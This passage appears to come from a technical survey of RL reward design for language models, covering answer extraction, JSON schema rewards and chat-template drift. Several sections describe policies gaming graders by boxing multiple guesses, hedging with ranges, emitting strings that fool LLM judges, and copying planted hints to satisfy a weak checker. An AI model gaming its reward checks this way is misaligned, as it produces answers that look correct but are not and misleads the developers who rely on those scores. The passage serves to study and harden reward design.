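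Fine-tuning before RL harms the final model if the examples demonstrate reasoning poorly. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short solutions. The fine-tuned model started RL with higher accuracy than the base model, but ended with lower accuracy than the base model trained with RL alone. Fine-tuning for 500 steps did more harm than fine-tuning for 100. They suggest that long solutions, which Yan and colleagues used, might avoid the problem.

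### Strict and flexible scores for the same model

Grading the same responses with both a strict and a flexible extractor, as in the earlier comparison on Qwen3-8B, separates a model's ability to solve problems from its ability to write answers the grader can read. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) did this for a set of models trained from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions.

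Researchers had another language model write 50 reward functions, tested each one in a short GRPO run, and then combined the best ones. All the runs also used three fixed rewards, two for tags and one for the answer. The models were evaluated on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. A strict grader read only the text between the solution tags. If it found nothing, a flexible grader searched the whole response for a number.

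For the five combinations with at least five added rewards and full-length training, flexible grading raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points. The best of them went from 66.0% to 67.3%. For the combination with three added rewards, flexible grading raised accuracy by 9.2 points, from 58.5% to 67.7%.

The ranking depends on how answers are graded. Under strict grading, the three-reward model was significantly worse than all five of the larger combinations, and Ahmadi and colleagues treat that order as one of their robust findings. Under flexible grading, it matches or slightly beats the best of them. Based on the published recall figures, about 19% of its responses had no readable answer, compared with 8% for the best combination. Compared with the three-reward model, the additional rewards seem to have mainly improved the use of the tags.

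The paper's main metric can't reveal this. Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the rewards by F1, which they chose because it balances correctness against format. They count a wrong readable answer as a false positive and an unreadable answer as a false negative. Every question then falls into one of three groups, and the formula reduces to

F1 = 2 × strict accuracy / (1 + strict accuracy)

An accuracy of 66.0% gives an F1 of 0.795, the published figure. F1 therefore always ranks models in the same order as strict accuracy and does not distinguish wrong answers from unreadable ones.

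A flexible grader can also be wrong, because the number it finds may be an intermediate result, so small differences between strict and flexible scores mean little. A nine-point difference in one model and a one-point difference in another is harder to dismiss, particularly when both models are tested on the same problems with the same grader.

### Giving the base model more attempts

Another test uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a base model's only weakness is that it often omits the box, it should match the trained model when given more attempts, because at least one of its correct answers will probably be boxed.

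In the invented example, the model solved 60% of problems and boxed half of its answers. Suppose instead that it has a 60% chance of solving each problem on every attempt. Its chance of giving a correct, boxed answer is then 30% before training and 57% after. With eight attempts, its chance of giving at least one such answer is 94% before training and nearly 100% after. With 64 attempts, both chances are nearly 100%.

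Qwen2.5-Math-7B behaves similarly. Xin and colleagues report that the base model's pass@64 on MATH500 was 94.0%, the same as after format-only training and 0.4 points below the model with the accuracy reward. The accuracy reward raised the score by ten points (three problems) on AIME 2024 but lowered it by two points on a third benchmark. The researchers take these results as evidence that none of their rewards taught the model new mathematics.

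Pass@64 can also hide real progress. A model that solves a problem in only 3% of attempts has an 86% chance of solving it at least once in 64. If training raised that rate to 60%, most users would call the model better at mathematics, yet pass@64 would rise by only 14 points. Equal pass@64 values before and after training are consistent with improved boxing of answers, but also with a model that has become much more reliable. Flexible grading of single attempts would distinguish the two.

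A gap between the base and trained models is more informative if it persists over many attempts. Zeng and colleagues tested Mistral-Small-24B on two competition benchmarks before and after RL, with up to 128 attempts per problem, and the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead. Better boxing of answers is unlikely to explain this, since the base model already scored 78.6% on GSM8K in one attempt and so must have given readable answers most of the time, at least on easier problems. Checking and backtracking in the model's reasoning also rose from almost no responses to about half, as labelled by a language model. These gains came from rewarding correct answers, without any reward for format.

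## Several final answers in one response

A grader that searches a whole response for an answer may find more than one. Xie and colleagues saw their policy guess repeatedly on the Logic-RL puzzles. Whether such guessing increases the reward depends on which guesses the answer extractor reads, and the rules that prevent this increase also reject some correct solutions.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a policy has narrowed a question down to four answers, A, B, C and D, which are correct with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It can box one or more of them. The table gives the expected reward under four extraction rules, where an accepted response earns 1 and any other earns 0.

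| Answers boxed, in order | Any match counts | First box counts | Last box counts | Exactly one box allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A, B, C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the grader accepts a response when any boxed answer matches, boxing three answers earns 0.9 on average, more than twice as much as the best single answer. Boxing all four earns the full reward every time. On a multiple-choice question, the policy could do this by copying the options.

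GRPO can teach this habit even if the policy does not calculate the odds. Suppose some responses in a group box only A and others box A, B and C. If A is correct, all of them earn 1, and if D is correct, all of them earn 0, so neither case provides a training signal. If B or C is correct, which happens half the time, only the lists earn 1. The update therefore favours lists on half of these questions and does not discourage them on the rest.

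If only the first or only the last box counts, a list can't earn more than 0.4. It still earns 0.4 when A is in the position that counts, so the reward doesn't discourage lists either, and their frequency can drift during training. Only the exactly-one rule makes every list worse than a single answer.

Listing several answers increases the expected reward more on harder questions. If A were correct with probability 0.9, further answers could raise the chance of including the correct one by at most 0.1. The increase is also larger when there are few possible answers. The GLM-V Team (2025), in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, turned multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank questions before training its vision-language models, to remove the noise from random guessing. This should also make listing answers less effective, since a policy can't list every possible answer to an open question.

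### What the strict rules cost

Correct solutions can also contain several boxes. The next table shows four invented responses to the question "A shop takes 25% off a $40 shirt. What does the shirt cost now?" The correct answer is 30.

| Response | Any match | First box | Last box | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes the discount, 10, then the price, 30 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boxes 30, then boxes 10 in a remark about the discount | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
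| Boxes 30, then boxes it again in a summary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boxes 30, then changes its answer to 50 and boxes that | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first three responses solve the problem, but the exactly-one rule gives all of them 0. The first-box rule rejects the solution that boxes an intermediate result. It would also reject a response that boxes a wrong answer and then boxes the right one. The last-box rule handles both cases but fails when another box follows the final answer. The fourth response ends on a wrong answer but gets full reward if any matching box counts or if only the first box counts.

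A less harsh way to discourage lists is to accept any match but divide the reward by the number of different answers. Three answers then earn 0.9 / 3 = 0.3 on average, less than the 0.4 for A alone. A list can never earn more on average than its most likely answer alone, because the average of the probabilities can't exceed the highest. The solution that boxes 10 and then 30 would earn 0.5.

Another option is to grade the last box and add a small bonus when a correct response has only one box. As with the bonus for tags, a small bonus should be enough under GRPO to teach the policy to box only one answer. The solution that boxes an intermediate result first still earns 1. Both options are based only on arithmetic and would need testing in a real run.

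Some questions have several correct values. For example, the equation x² = 9 has the solutions 3 and −3. The policy can put both in one box, but the comparison must then require exactly that set. If one correct value were enough, "3, −3, 5" would pass too.

It is unclear how often a correct solution loses its reward because of an extra box. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give a related figure for missing boxes. They compared a checker that reads the last box with a manual check of 200 responses. The two agreed on 195, and the other five were correct answers without a box.

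Frequent false rejections can do a lot of damage. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, simulated a checker that rejected 45% of correct answers in risky formats, such as decimals or answers without a box, and 5% of other correct answers. It also accepted 20% of wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6% after training with this checker. Because the simulation included both types of error, the rejections did not necessarily cause the drop.

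The average rose to 31.9% when the researchers corrected for false rejections. Their method replaces the GRPO advantage with a fixed weight that depends on *r*, the estimated share of correct responses that the checker rejects. An accepted response gets a weight of *r* and a rejected one gets *r* − 1. At *r* = 0.2 the weights are +0.2 and −0.8, and at *r* = 0.45 they are +0.45 and −0.55, so a rejection counts for less when the checker makes more of these mistakes. In runs with a real checker, they estimated *r* by having a small language model recheck a tenth of the rejected responses. But all rejected responses get the same weight, so the method still treats a correct solution with an extra box like a wrong answer, a problem that a better extractor would fix directly.

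### How recent work defines a valid answer

Cai and colleagues read the last box in a response. Lyu and colleagues read the last box that isn't empty. If there is no box, they pass the last 1,000 characters to a language model judge.

In an example from Cai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was asked to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. It copied the series incorrectly and then printed an empty box over and over. None of the boxes holds an answer, so this is repetition rather than guessing. Cai and colleagues introduce the examples in their appendix as failures observed during RL but attribute this response to the base model, so it is unclear whether RL had anything to do with it.

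Suppose the model had boxed −50 before it began to repeat itself. A plain last-box rule would have extracted an empty answer and given the response a reward of 0. Lyu and colleagues' rule would have extracted −50 and given full reward, which would also have reinforced the endless boxes. The EOS requirement that Tang and colleagues used against garbled text would help here too.

The GLM-V Team allows only one marked answer in each example it uses to fine-tune its models before RL. It marks this answer with a pair of special tokens instead of `\boxed{}`, which is hard to parse when the answer is something like a complex function call. The team prefers explicit markers to extraction by a language model, which often picked out the wrong text, particularly from answers that looped or became very long.

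Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use the strictest rule. A response earns 0 unless it contains exactly one "Final answer:" field, on its last non-blank line. They also count every response in an invalid format as incorrect, so their results can't be used to measure how often the rule rejects a right answer. A response with the right answer and a second answer field lowers the policy's measured accuracy and is never counted as a checker error.

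Their experiment also shows the limits of a strict answer field. The task was to replace six digits with twelve according to given rules, and a deliberately weak checker compared only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. The researchers first fine-tuned a small model on examples, some of which copied the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of test responses, each of which had exactly one final answer. Only 2.2% of test responses were correct, down from 30.5% before RL.

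### Hedging inside a single answer

A policy can also cover several possibilities with one answer. In pilot experiments by the GLM-V Team, a model trained for more than 500 iterations answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a question about speed in relativity with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some of the language models used as graders accepted such answers.

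All four extraction rules would pass these answers to the grader, since each response needs only one box. "Between 0 and 10" covers eleven whole numbers, which would take eleven boxes to list separately. If the judge accepts any range that contains the reference answer, the policy can earn the reward without finding the exact count, as long as the count is no higher than 10. The comparison step has to prevent this, for instance by accepting only a single number when the reference answer is a number.

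The rules the GLM-V Team later published do this for mathematics, where a program compares numeric answers within a tolerance. For general questions about images, the program first checks for an exact match, and a language model judges any answer that fails. A hedged answer always fails the exact match, so the language model would still judge it.

The hybrid grader that Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested in *From Accuracy to Robustness* has the same weakness, because a language model re-examines every response that the rule-based check rejects. This step is still useful, since the rule-based checkers in their tests recognized only 86% of correct answers on average. Adding a language model raised the trained policy's average score from 55.0% to 57.3%. A developer could keep the language model but first reject any answer that gives a range where the question asks for one value.

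### Text that persuades the judge

Judges sometimes accept text that contains no answer. One judge tested by Lyu and colleagues accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. These strings offer no candidate values, so the error comes from the judge rather than from hedging, and changing which box the extractor reads would not correct it.

The response with empty boxes in the series problem is another example. The rule-based checker rejected it, but a language model grader accepted it. Across 500 problems, the language model grader accepted 168 wrong responses and the rule-based checker accepted none. Cai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards from each grader. The trained model averaged 41.1% with the rule-based checker and 29.6% with the language model grader.

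Making a judge more accurate does not necessarily make it harder to exploit. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge, which improved its accuracy on a fixed set of responses, but the policy learned to exploit the judge during RL.

A developer can find out why a judge accepted a response by grading it again with a wrong reference answer. Suppose the true count is 7 and the developer changes the reference to 25. A judge that accepted "a correct number between 0 and 10" because 7 lies in the range should now reject it. If the judge still accepts it, the wording, perhaps the word "correct", probably caused the acceptance. A list of boxed answers should also lose its reward unless it contains 25. A judge that accepts "{" would probably accept it with either reference.

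### Whether RL makes lists more common

The work discussed here gives isolated examples of responses with several final answers but does not measure how quickly such responses become more common during RL. A developer could measure this by logging the number of different boxed answers in each response throughout training, along with how often the correct answer is not the last one.

Taking the same count before training would give a rough idea of the risk. Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as the expected number of rewarded responses per training step that contain it. In all 12 main runs where the policy learned to exploit the judge, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 did so.

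Their runs sampled 256 responses per step. If 1% of those boxed A, B and C, and the grader accepted any match, the exposure would be 256 × 0.01 × 0.9, or about 2.3. That is just above the lowest value at which a pattern took hold, but the comparison is rough because the researchers used one small policy and had planted the patterns by fine-tuning. They also point out that a pattern gains on average only if the grader accepts it more often than the other responses in its group. Lists meet this condition when any match counts, with an acceptance rate of 0.9 against 0.4 for the other responses, but not under the other three rules.

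## Broken JSON and rewards for valid structure

A developer can avoid most of the trouble caused by responses with several final answers by asking for JSON, where the answer has its own named field. (If a response repeats a field name, Python's JSON parser keeps only the last value.) But JSON is easier to break than `\boxed{}`, because one missing bracket or comma makes the whole response unreadable to a strict parser, including the fields that the policy wrote correctly.

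### Parsing, schema and values

Suppose a policy has to extract a sale from the sentence "The shop sold a shirt for $30." The developer supplies a JSON schema, which describes the fields an object must have and the type of each. This schema requires two fields, a string called `item` and a number called `price`.

| Response | Parses as JSON | Satisfies the schema | Values are right |
|---|---|---|---|
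| `{"item": "shirt", "price": 30` | No | No | No |
| `{"item": "shirt", "price": "thirty"}` | Yes | No | No |
| `{"item": "", "price": 0}` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `{"item": "jacket", "price": 85}` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `{"item": "shirt", "price": 30}` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A reward for parsing gives the last four responses the same score, and a reward for satisfying the schema gives the last three the same score. A stricter schema could require a non-empty item and a price above zero, which would reject the third response. It couldn't reject the jacket response, because the correct values are in the sentence, not the schema.

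LaTeX backslashes in a JSON string can make the response unparseable or change its content. JSON uses a backslash to introduce special characters, so a LaTeX command inside a string needs two. If the policy writes `"\pi"`, the response doesn't parse, because `\p` has no meaning in JSON. `"\frac{1}{2}"` does parse, but `\f` stands for a form feed, so the grader receives an invisible character followed by `rac{1}{2}`. The altered value still passes any schema check that requires only a string.

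### Partial credit for a string that breaks

In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on about 37,000 schemas from public repositories. (A different team wrote *PrAg-PO*.) In the basic task, the model writes any object that satisfies a long, nested schema. In two harder tasks, it must also either follow an instruction in a field's description or copy a string of special characters with the right escapes.

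Before training, Llama-3.2-3B succeeded on 28.5% of the test schemas overall and on 8.4% of the escape tasks. A policy that fails this often can learn little from an all-or-nothing validator. If the tasks are equally hard, a success rate of 8.4% means that about half of all groups of eight responses contain no valid response, and every response in those groups gets 0.

Schema Reinforcement Learning grades the failures too:

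1. The policy writes several responses for each schema.
2. A validator gives each response a correctness ratio, the share of its tokens that are correct.
3. If a response doesn't parse, the validator splits it at the error, pads it with control characters and checks what it can. The padding presumably closes the open brackets, so that the valid part can pass as a complete object.
4. The code subtracts the average score of the other responses to get an advantage. It adds a second advantage from a reward model that keeps learning during the run.

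Suppose four responses break after 20%, 50%, 50% and 80% of their tokens, with everything before the break correct. An all-or-nothing validator gives all four a reward of 0. If the reward is instead the correctness ratio, their advantages are −0.4, 0, 0 and +0.4, and the policy learns to get further before its first error.

The ratio measures progress rather than usability, so a response that lacks only its last bracket scores close to 1 even though a strict parser can't read it. One wrong token lowers the score by 0.1 in an object of ten tokens but by 0.01 in an object of 100, so a policy could raise its score by writing more fields.

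Lu and colleagues made another change, which they call Thoughts of Structure. The policy writes comments inside the object as it goes:

```
{
  // the schema wants a number, so no dollar sign
  "price": 30
}
```

This is JSON5, an extension of JSON that allows comments. The validator ignores them, but an ordinary JSON parser would reject the object, so an application has to strip the comments first.

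The next table shows what each change added to RL with an all-or-nothing validator, after 10,000 samples.

| Llama-3.2-3B | Test schemas satisfied |
|---|---|
| Before RL | 28.5% |
| All-or-nothing validator | 31.2% |
| With partial credit | 35.6% |
| With comments | 44.9% |

In this short test, partial credit for failures added 4.4 points, while comments that let the policy reason about each field added 13.7. In the main runs, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 72.5%, compared with 56.5% for supervised fine-tuning. An 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 36.5% to 79.7%, compared with 60.6% after fine-tuning.

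These scores mostly measure whether the output fits the schema, since the basic task doesn't define correct values. If a schema has no required fields, `{}` can be a perfect answer. Lu and colleagues also tested whether the models could answer questions correctly in JSON, and training had mixed effects. The smaller model gained three points on GSM8K but lost four on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The larger model lost five points on GSM8K.

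### Length in place of content

When every training example has a reference object, the reward can compare values directly. Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that converts manufacturing records into JSON. Their main reward is

reward = (key match + length ratio) / 2

The key match is the number of fields with the right value, divided by the number of distinct fields across the two objects. The length ratio is the shorter object's length divided by the longer one's. The code rounds the result to one decimal place, and a response that doesn't parse gets 0. A separate reward is 1 if the response has think and answer tags and 0 otherwise.

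Agarwal and colleagues do not say whether length means the number of fields or the number of characters. The table shows the shirt example under both readings.

| Response | Key match | Reward, counting fields | Reward, counting characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"item": "shirt", "price": 30}` | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| `{"item": "shirt"}` | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `{"item": "jacket", "price": 85}` | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
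| `{"item": "", "price": 0}` | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An object with the invented jacket gets the same reward as one with the right item but no price. For manufacturing records that a regulator may inspect, a false entry is probably worse than a missing one.

Length could matter even more on real records, which are nested. The published algorithm compares only the outermost fields, so one wrong value deep inside a section makes the whole section a mismatch. If no section in a group matches exactly, the rewards of the responses that parse differ only because of length. Agarwal and colleagues define a response's advantage as the share of other responses with a lower reward, so a lead of 0.1 counts as much as a lead of 0.9. The response with the best length could therefore get the maximum advantage even if all its values are wrong.

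It is unknown whether the policy exploited this. The finished model matched 62.4% of fields on average, compared with 41.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 42.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 10,000 examples after RL and did not train a version without the length term.

### Removing one reward at a time

Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, did test their reward's components separately. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write recipes as JSON, with a weighted sum of five terms:

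- validity, with a weight of 1, pays 1 if Python's parser can read the response
- structure, with a weight of 1, pays 1 if every required key appears in the response
- format, with a weight of 0.5, pays 0.5 for a markdown code block and 0.3 for a "json" label
- correctness, with a weight of 0.5, pays for word overlap with the reference recipe
- length, with a weight of 0.1, subtracts 0.1 if the response is too short or too long

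| Reward | Parses as JSON | Structural accuracy | Content accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five terms | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Without validity | 68.3% | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| Without structure | 90.5% | 45.6% | 85.0% |
| Without format | 88.2% | 87.1% | 84.2% |

Without the structure term, the policy still wrote valid JSON but often left out required fields such as the cooking steps. Parsing and completeness evidently needed separate rewards here.

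In the second row, 85.2% of responses are structurally accurate but only 68.3% parse, so at least 16.9% of all responses count as accurate even though no program can load them. The metric apparently checks for the required keys anywhere in the text, as the structure term does. A refusal containing the words "ingredients" and "steps" would then get credit for both keys.

Content accuracy stayed within two points throughout, even when the policy left out many fields, so it seems to be a poor measure of missing fields. Hu and Wu did not remove the correctness term, so the table can't show whether that term improved the recipes.

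Two of the reward terms also conflict as written. Python's parser rejects JSON inside a markdown code block, so a response could not earn both the validity reward and the code-block reward unless the reward code strips the block's markers before parsing. Some reported figures also disagree, such as the untrained baseline on one task, which is 15.2% in a table and 25.5% in the text. The large effects in the ablation are more credible than differences of two or three points.

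### Making the schema a multiplier

A sum can pay for valid structure around invented values. In *SO-Bench*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a product instead, to train a model that extracts data from images such as menus, receipts and charts. Their reward is

- −0.1, if the response isn't valid JSON
- 0.8 × *f*², if it is valid JSON but violates the schema
- *f*², if it also satisfies the schema

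where *f* is the share of reference fields that the response gets right. This is a form of gating, since satisfying the schema pays only when some values are right. The jacket and the empty object both get 0. An object with the right item and price, plus a field that the schema forbids, gets 0.8. A schema-compliant object needs about 89% of its fields right to earn as much.

A policy could add invented fields to a correct object without losing reward if the schema permits them, because *f* counts only how many reference fields the response recovers. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their evaluation metric, and the reward has the same weakness.

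RL raised the share of schema-compliant responses from 58.7% to 72.0% in a 3-billion-parameter model, but the share of correct fields only from 45.6% to 47.1%. The way the reward is calculated may partly explain the difference. For a response with 46% of its fields right, the reward rises by 0.27 when broken JSON becomes valid and by another 0.04 when the object satisfies the schema. Getting another tenth of the fields right then adds only 0.10, and reading a menu correctly is probably harder for a small model than writing valid JSON.

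Supervised fine-tuning on the same 14,000 examples worked better, with 81.3% of responses satisfying the schema and 54.9% of fields correct. Feng and colleagues suggest that a small model learns more from a stronger model's answers than from its own attempts.

Larger models also often produce valid structure with wrong values. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the tested models at extracting values, satisfied the schema in 97.7% of responses but got every field right in only 18.9%. Some of the remaining responses contained correct values in different words, which were marked wrong under the matching rule.

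### Constrained decoding and the length limit

Constrained decoding prevents structural errors during generation, without any training. The software compiles the schema into a set of states and tracks which tokens could come next in a valid object. At each step it sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and samples from the valid ones. After `"price":` the model can't produce a quotation mark, so it can't write "thirty", but it can still produce digits, including the invented price of 85.

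Hu and Wu applied Outlines, a library for constrained decoding, to Qwen3-4B. Every response parsed, compared with 92.1% for their RL-trained model, but content accuracy was lower, at 79.5% versus 84.5%. Generation also slowed from about 91 tokens per second to 15, though newer libraries try to reduce this slowdown.

Feng and colleagues also found that structured output made the content less accurate. They ran six GPT and Gemini models on about 1,200 examples, once with the provider's structured-output mode and once with ordinary instructions. All six got fewer fields right in the structured mode, by 1.7 to 5.1 points. Even in that mode, some responses broke the schema, with between 94.5% and 99.8% satisfying it.

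Truncation is one reason a guarantee can fail. The software can prevent the model from stopping early by forbidding the EOS token until the object is complete, but it can't extend the length limit. If the limit cuts a response off at `{"item": "shirt", "pri`, the result is unusable even though every token was permitted. The constraint also doesn't force the model to finish within the limit, because a string can usually hold any number of characters.

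Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, encountered broken JSON while training models to report their confidence in their answers. They sampled 1,024 responses per dataset from a small Qwen2.5 model, using constrained decoding and a limit of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. Between five and nine responses per dataset were still invalid. Their JSON object places the reasoning before the answer and the confidence value, so a response that runs out of tokens while reasoning loses both. Putting the answer first would protect it from truncation, but the model would then have to answer before reasoning.

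In some of their RL runs, Tan and colleagues repaired broken JSON before grading it, by escaping stray quotation marks and correcting other syntax errors. Repair allows answers that a strict parser would reject to be graded, but it can also change a value. For example, if the length limit cuts off `"price": 30` after the 3, adding the missing bracket gives a valid object with a price of 3.

Constrained decoding can also hide format problems during RL. If the software blocks every token that would break the format, the policy never samples one and never gets a lower reward for it. The policy may still assign those tokens a high probability and could produce them when it runs without the constraint.

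### Format rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 5

Tan and colleagues added a format reward for readable JSON and set its size differently by model and task. For Qwen3-4B, it was 0.1 on reading-comprehension questions and 0.5 on mathematics. For Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, it was 5 on the same reading questions, 50 times the value for Qwen3-4B. They observed that Gemma needed a high format reward to reduce the risk of training collapse.

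Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which often cancels such differences in weight. Tan and colleagues left out this division, so the size of the reward mattered. The table shows the advantages for an invented group of eight responses, in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and one response is unreadable.

| Response | Format reward 0.1 | Format reward 0.5 | Format reward 5 |
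|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, valid JSON (three responses) | +0.64 | +0.69 | +1.25 |
| Wrong, valid JSON (four responses) | −0.36 | −0.31 | +0.25 |
| Unreadable (one response) | −0.46 | −0.81 | −4.75 |

At 0.1, the update discourages broken JSON only slightly more than a wrong answer. At 5 it discourages broken JSON very strongly, but it also reinforces the wrong answers. This side effect disappears once all eight responses are valid. (Many of the rewards in the study also penalize an unreadable answer as if it were a wrong one given with full confidence, which makes broken JSON more costly than the table shows.)

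The need for a large reward is consistent with NVIDIA's tool-calling experiment, where the policy lost its format completely under a version of GRPO without the division. But Gemma's training also used a learning rate five to ten times as high as Qwen3's, and it used DAPO because the first algorithm had been unstable. With a lower learning rate, a smaller format reward might have been enough to prevent the collapse.

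Gemma was also trained without constrained decoding. Tan and colleagues found that constrained decoding made its output invalid more often, possibly because Gemma tended to write something the schema forbade, such as a markdown code block around the object. When the constraint blocks a model's preferred token, the model must choose from tokens it gave low probability, and it may then keep generating text inside a string until it reaches the length limit. Comparing how often responses reach the limit with and without the constraint would test this explanation.

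### Malformed tool calls

Agents often use JSON to call tools. The policy writes an object with the tool's name and inputs, and a program parses it and runs the tool. If the object is malformed, the tool normally doesn't run, and the agent has to try again or continue without the result.

RL can reduce these errors without eliminating them. In Hu and Wu's tool-use test, 21.5% of responses failed to parse after supervised fine-tuning and 5.5% after RL. If errors are independent, an agent that makes ten calls at the lower rate would still have a 43% chance of at least one malformed call.

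A malformed tool call can also be mistaken for a correct decision not to call a tool. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use, includes requests where no available tool is suitable and the right response is to call nothing. When Lu and colleagues ran its tests with JSON output, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B got only 0.4% of simple calls right but passed 60.1% of the tests that required no call. They attribute this to its inability to produce valid calls. A developer can avoid the confusion by counting failed attempts separately from decisions not to call.

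After Schema Reinforcement Learning, the same model got 72.1% of simple calls right and passed 65.7% of the no-call tests. Supervised fine-tuning also got 72.1% of simple calls right but passed only 25.5% of the no-call tests, because the fine-tuned model called tools far too often. Most of RL's lead in the overall score, 70.1% against 52.7%, therefore came from declining unsuitable calls rather than writing better ones.

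The order was reversed for the 3-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning scored 64.1% overall and RL scored 57.0%, although Lu and colleagues describe the RL result as superior. The RL model was also worse at simple calls, getting 65.5% right compared with 74.0% for the fine-tuned model. Lu and colleagues point out that the RL model had no reference answers to learn from, while the fine-tuning data included about 50,000 tool-calling examples. Rewards from a schema validator can train a policy to write well-formed calls, but they don't indicate which tool or inputs a request needs.

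## Chat-template drift in multi-turn training

An agent that calls a tool receives a result and then generates another response, so one rollout can span many turns. Between turns, software decodes the policy's tokens into messages, and a chat template and tokenizer turn the messages back into tokens. These conversions can cause three different faults:

- The template alters a response before the grader reads it, so a correct format earns nothing.
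- Earlier turns come back as tokens that the policy never sampled, so training updates the policy on the wrong sequence.
- Training and deployment use different templates, so the policy has to work with a layout it did not learn.

The policy's output may be sound in all three cases. A policy that writes role markers itself or makes up the result of a tool call has a different problem, though the transcript can look much the same.

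### A format reward that no response could earn

In February 2025, the Open-R1 team was puzzled that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did not seem to follow the format reward, while Qwen and Llama models did so almost immediately. In *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models and RL format reward*, team member lewtun traced the problem to the chat template.

lewtun asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for the sum of 1 and 1. The model reasoned, closed its think block and boxed the answer, 2. The response had no opening think tag because DeepSeek's template had already put one at the end of the prompt. When lewtun passed the conversation through the template again, the template removed the reasoning, because it keeps only the part of an assistant message after the closing think tag.

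| Version of the response | Opening think tag | Closing think tag | Answer tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model generated it | No | Yes | No |
| After the template rendered it again | No | No | No |
| As generated, with the opening tag restored | Yes | Yes | No |

Open-R1's format check required both pairs of tags, so it would reject all three versions. The default system prompt specifies answer tags, but the distilled models don't naturally write them.

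The thread contains two explanations for the missing reward. lewtun blamed the deleted reasoning, arguing that the training code wrapped responses in the template. According to a later comment, which cited the code that calls the reward function, the check ran only on the response, while the opening tag was in the prompt. If so, the missing tag alone made every response fail, and the deletion played no part.

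Under either explanation, the format reward was almost always 0, so it provided no training signal. With an additive reward, the policy can still learn from the accuracy reward, but a gated reward can remove that signal too. For example, *AT2PO* (Zong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents with a reward of −1 for any response in the wrong format, even if its answer is correct.

One fix in the thread restores the opening tag before the check runs and no longer requires answer tags. Open-R1 also let users supply their own chat template so they could keep the reasoning visible. lewtun thought these models probably didn't need a format reward at all.

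A format reward can also stay at 0 for other reasons. Another comment in the thread reports that SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct learned both the format and the task when the learning rate rose gradually over the first tenth of training. Without this warm-up, the model learned the task faster but its format reward stayed at 0.

### One exchange, two token sequences

Re-rendering can damage training even when the grader has scored the right text. Suppose an agent has to find a failing test. In its first turn, it reasons, writes "I will run the tests, having read the code" and calls a tool. The harness, the program that runs the agent's tools and keeps its message history, then prepares the second turn.

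| Step | Effect on the first response |
|---|---|
| Sampling | The policy generates "having" as `h` and `aving`, and its call as `{"cmd":"pytest"}` |
| Decoding | The tokens become text, which doesn't record where one token ended and the next began |
| Parsing | The software separates the reasoning from the call and stores the call as an object |
| Rendering | The template writes out the whole history again, with the call as `{"cmd": "pytest"}` and perhaps without the earlier reasoning |
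| Tokenizing | "having" becomes `hav` and `ing` |

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these changes and is the source of the example with two versions of "having". It identifies three mechanisms.

The first is that rendering a whole conversation can give a different result from rendering its parts and joining them:

Template(A ‖ B) ≠ Template(A) ‖ Template(B)

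where ‖ joins two sequences. A template may add a line break between messages or drop a marker from an older one, as Qwen3's template does with its empty think tags.

Another mechanism is the one behind the earlier "hello" example. For a sampled sequence *a*, it is possible that

Tokenize(Decode(*a*)) ≠ *a*

In the last mechanism, the software that handles tool calls may repair or reformat a call before passing it on. In the example, it adds a space after the colon.

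Only the change to "having" leaves the text intact, and the other changes can be much larger. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) train an agent to work in a Linux terminal on runs that can last 300 turns or more. They describe templates that delete all reasoning before the latest user message. Their harness sends each tool result as a user message, so with these templates every new result would remove the reasoning that led to it.

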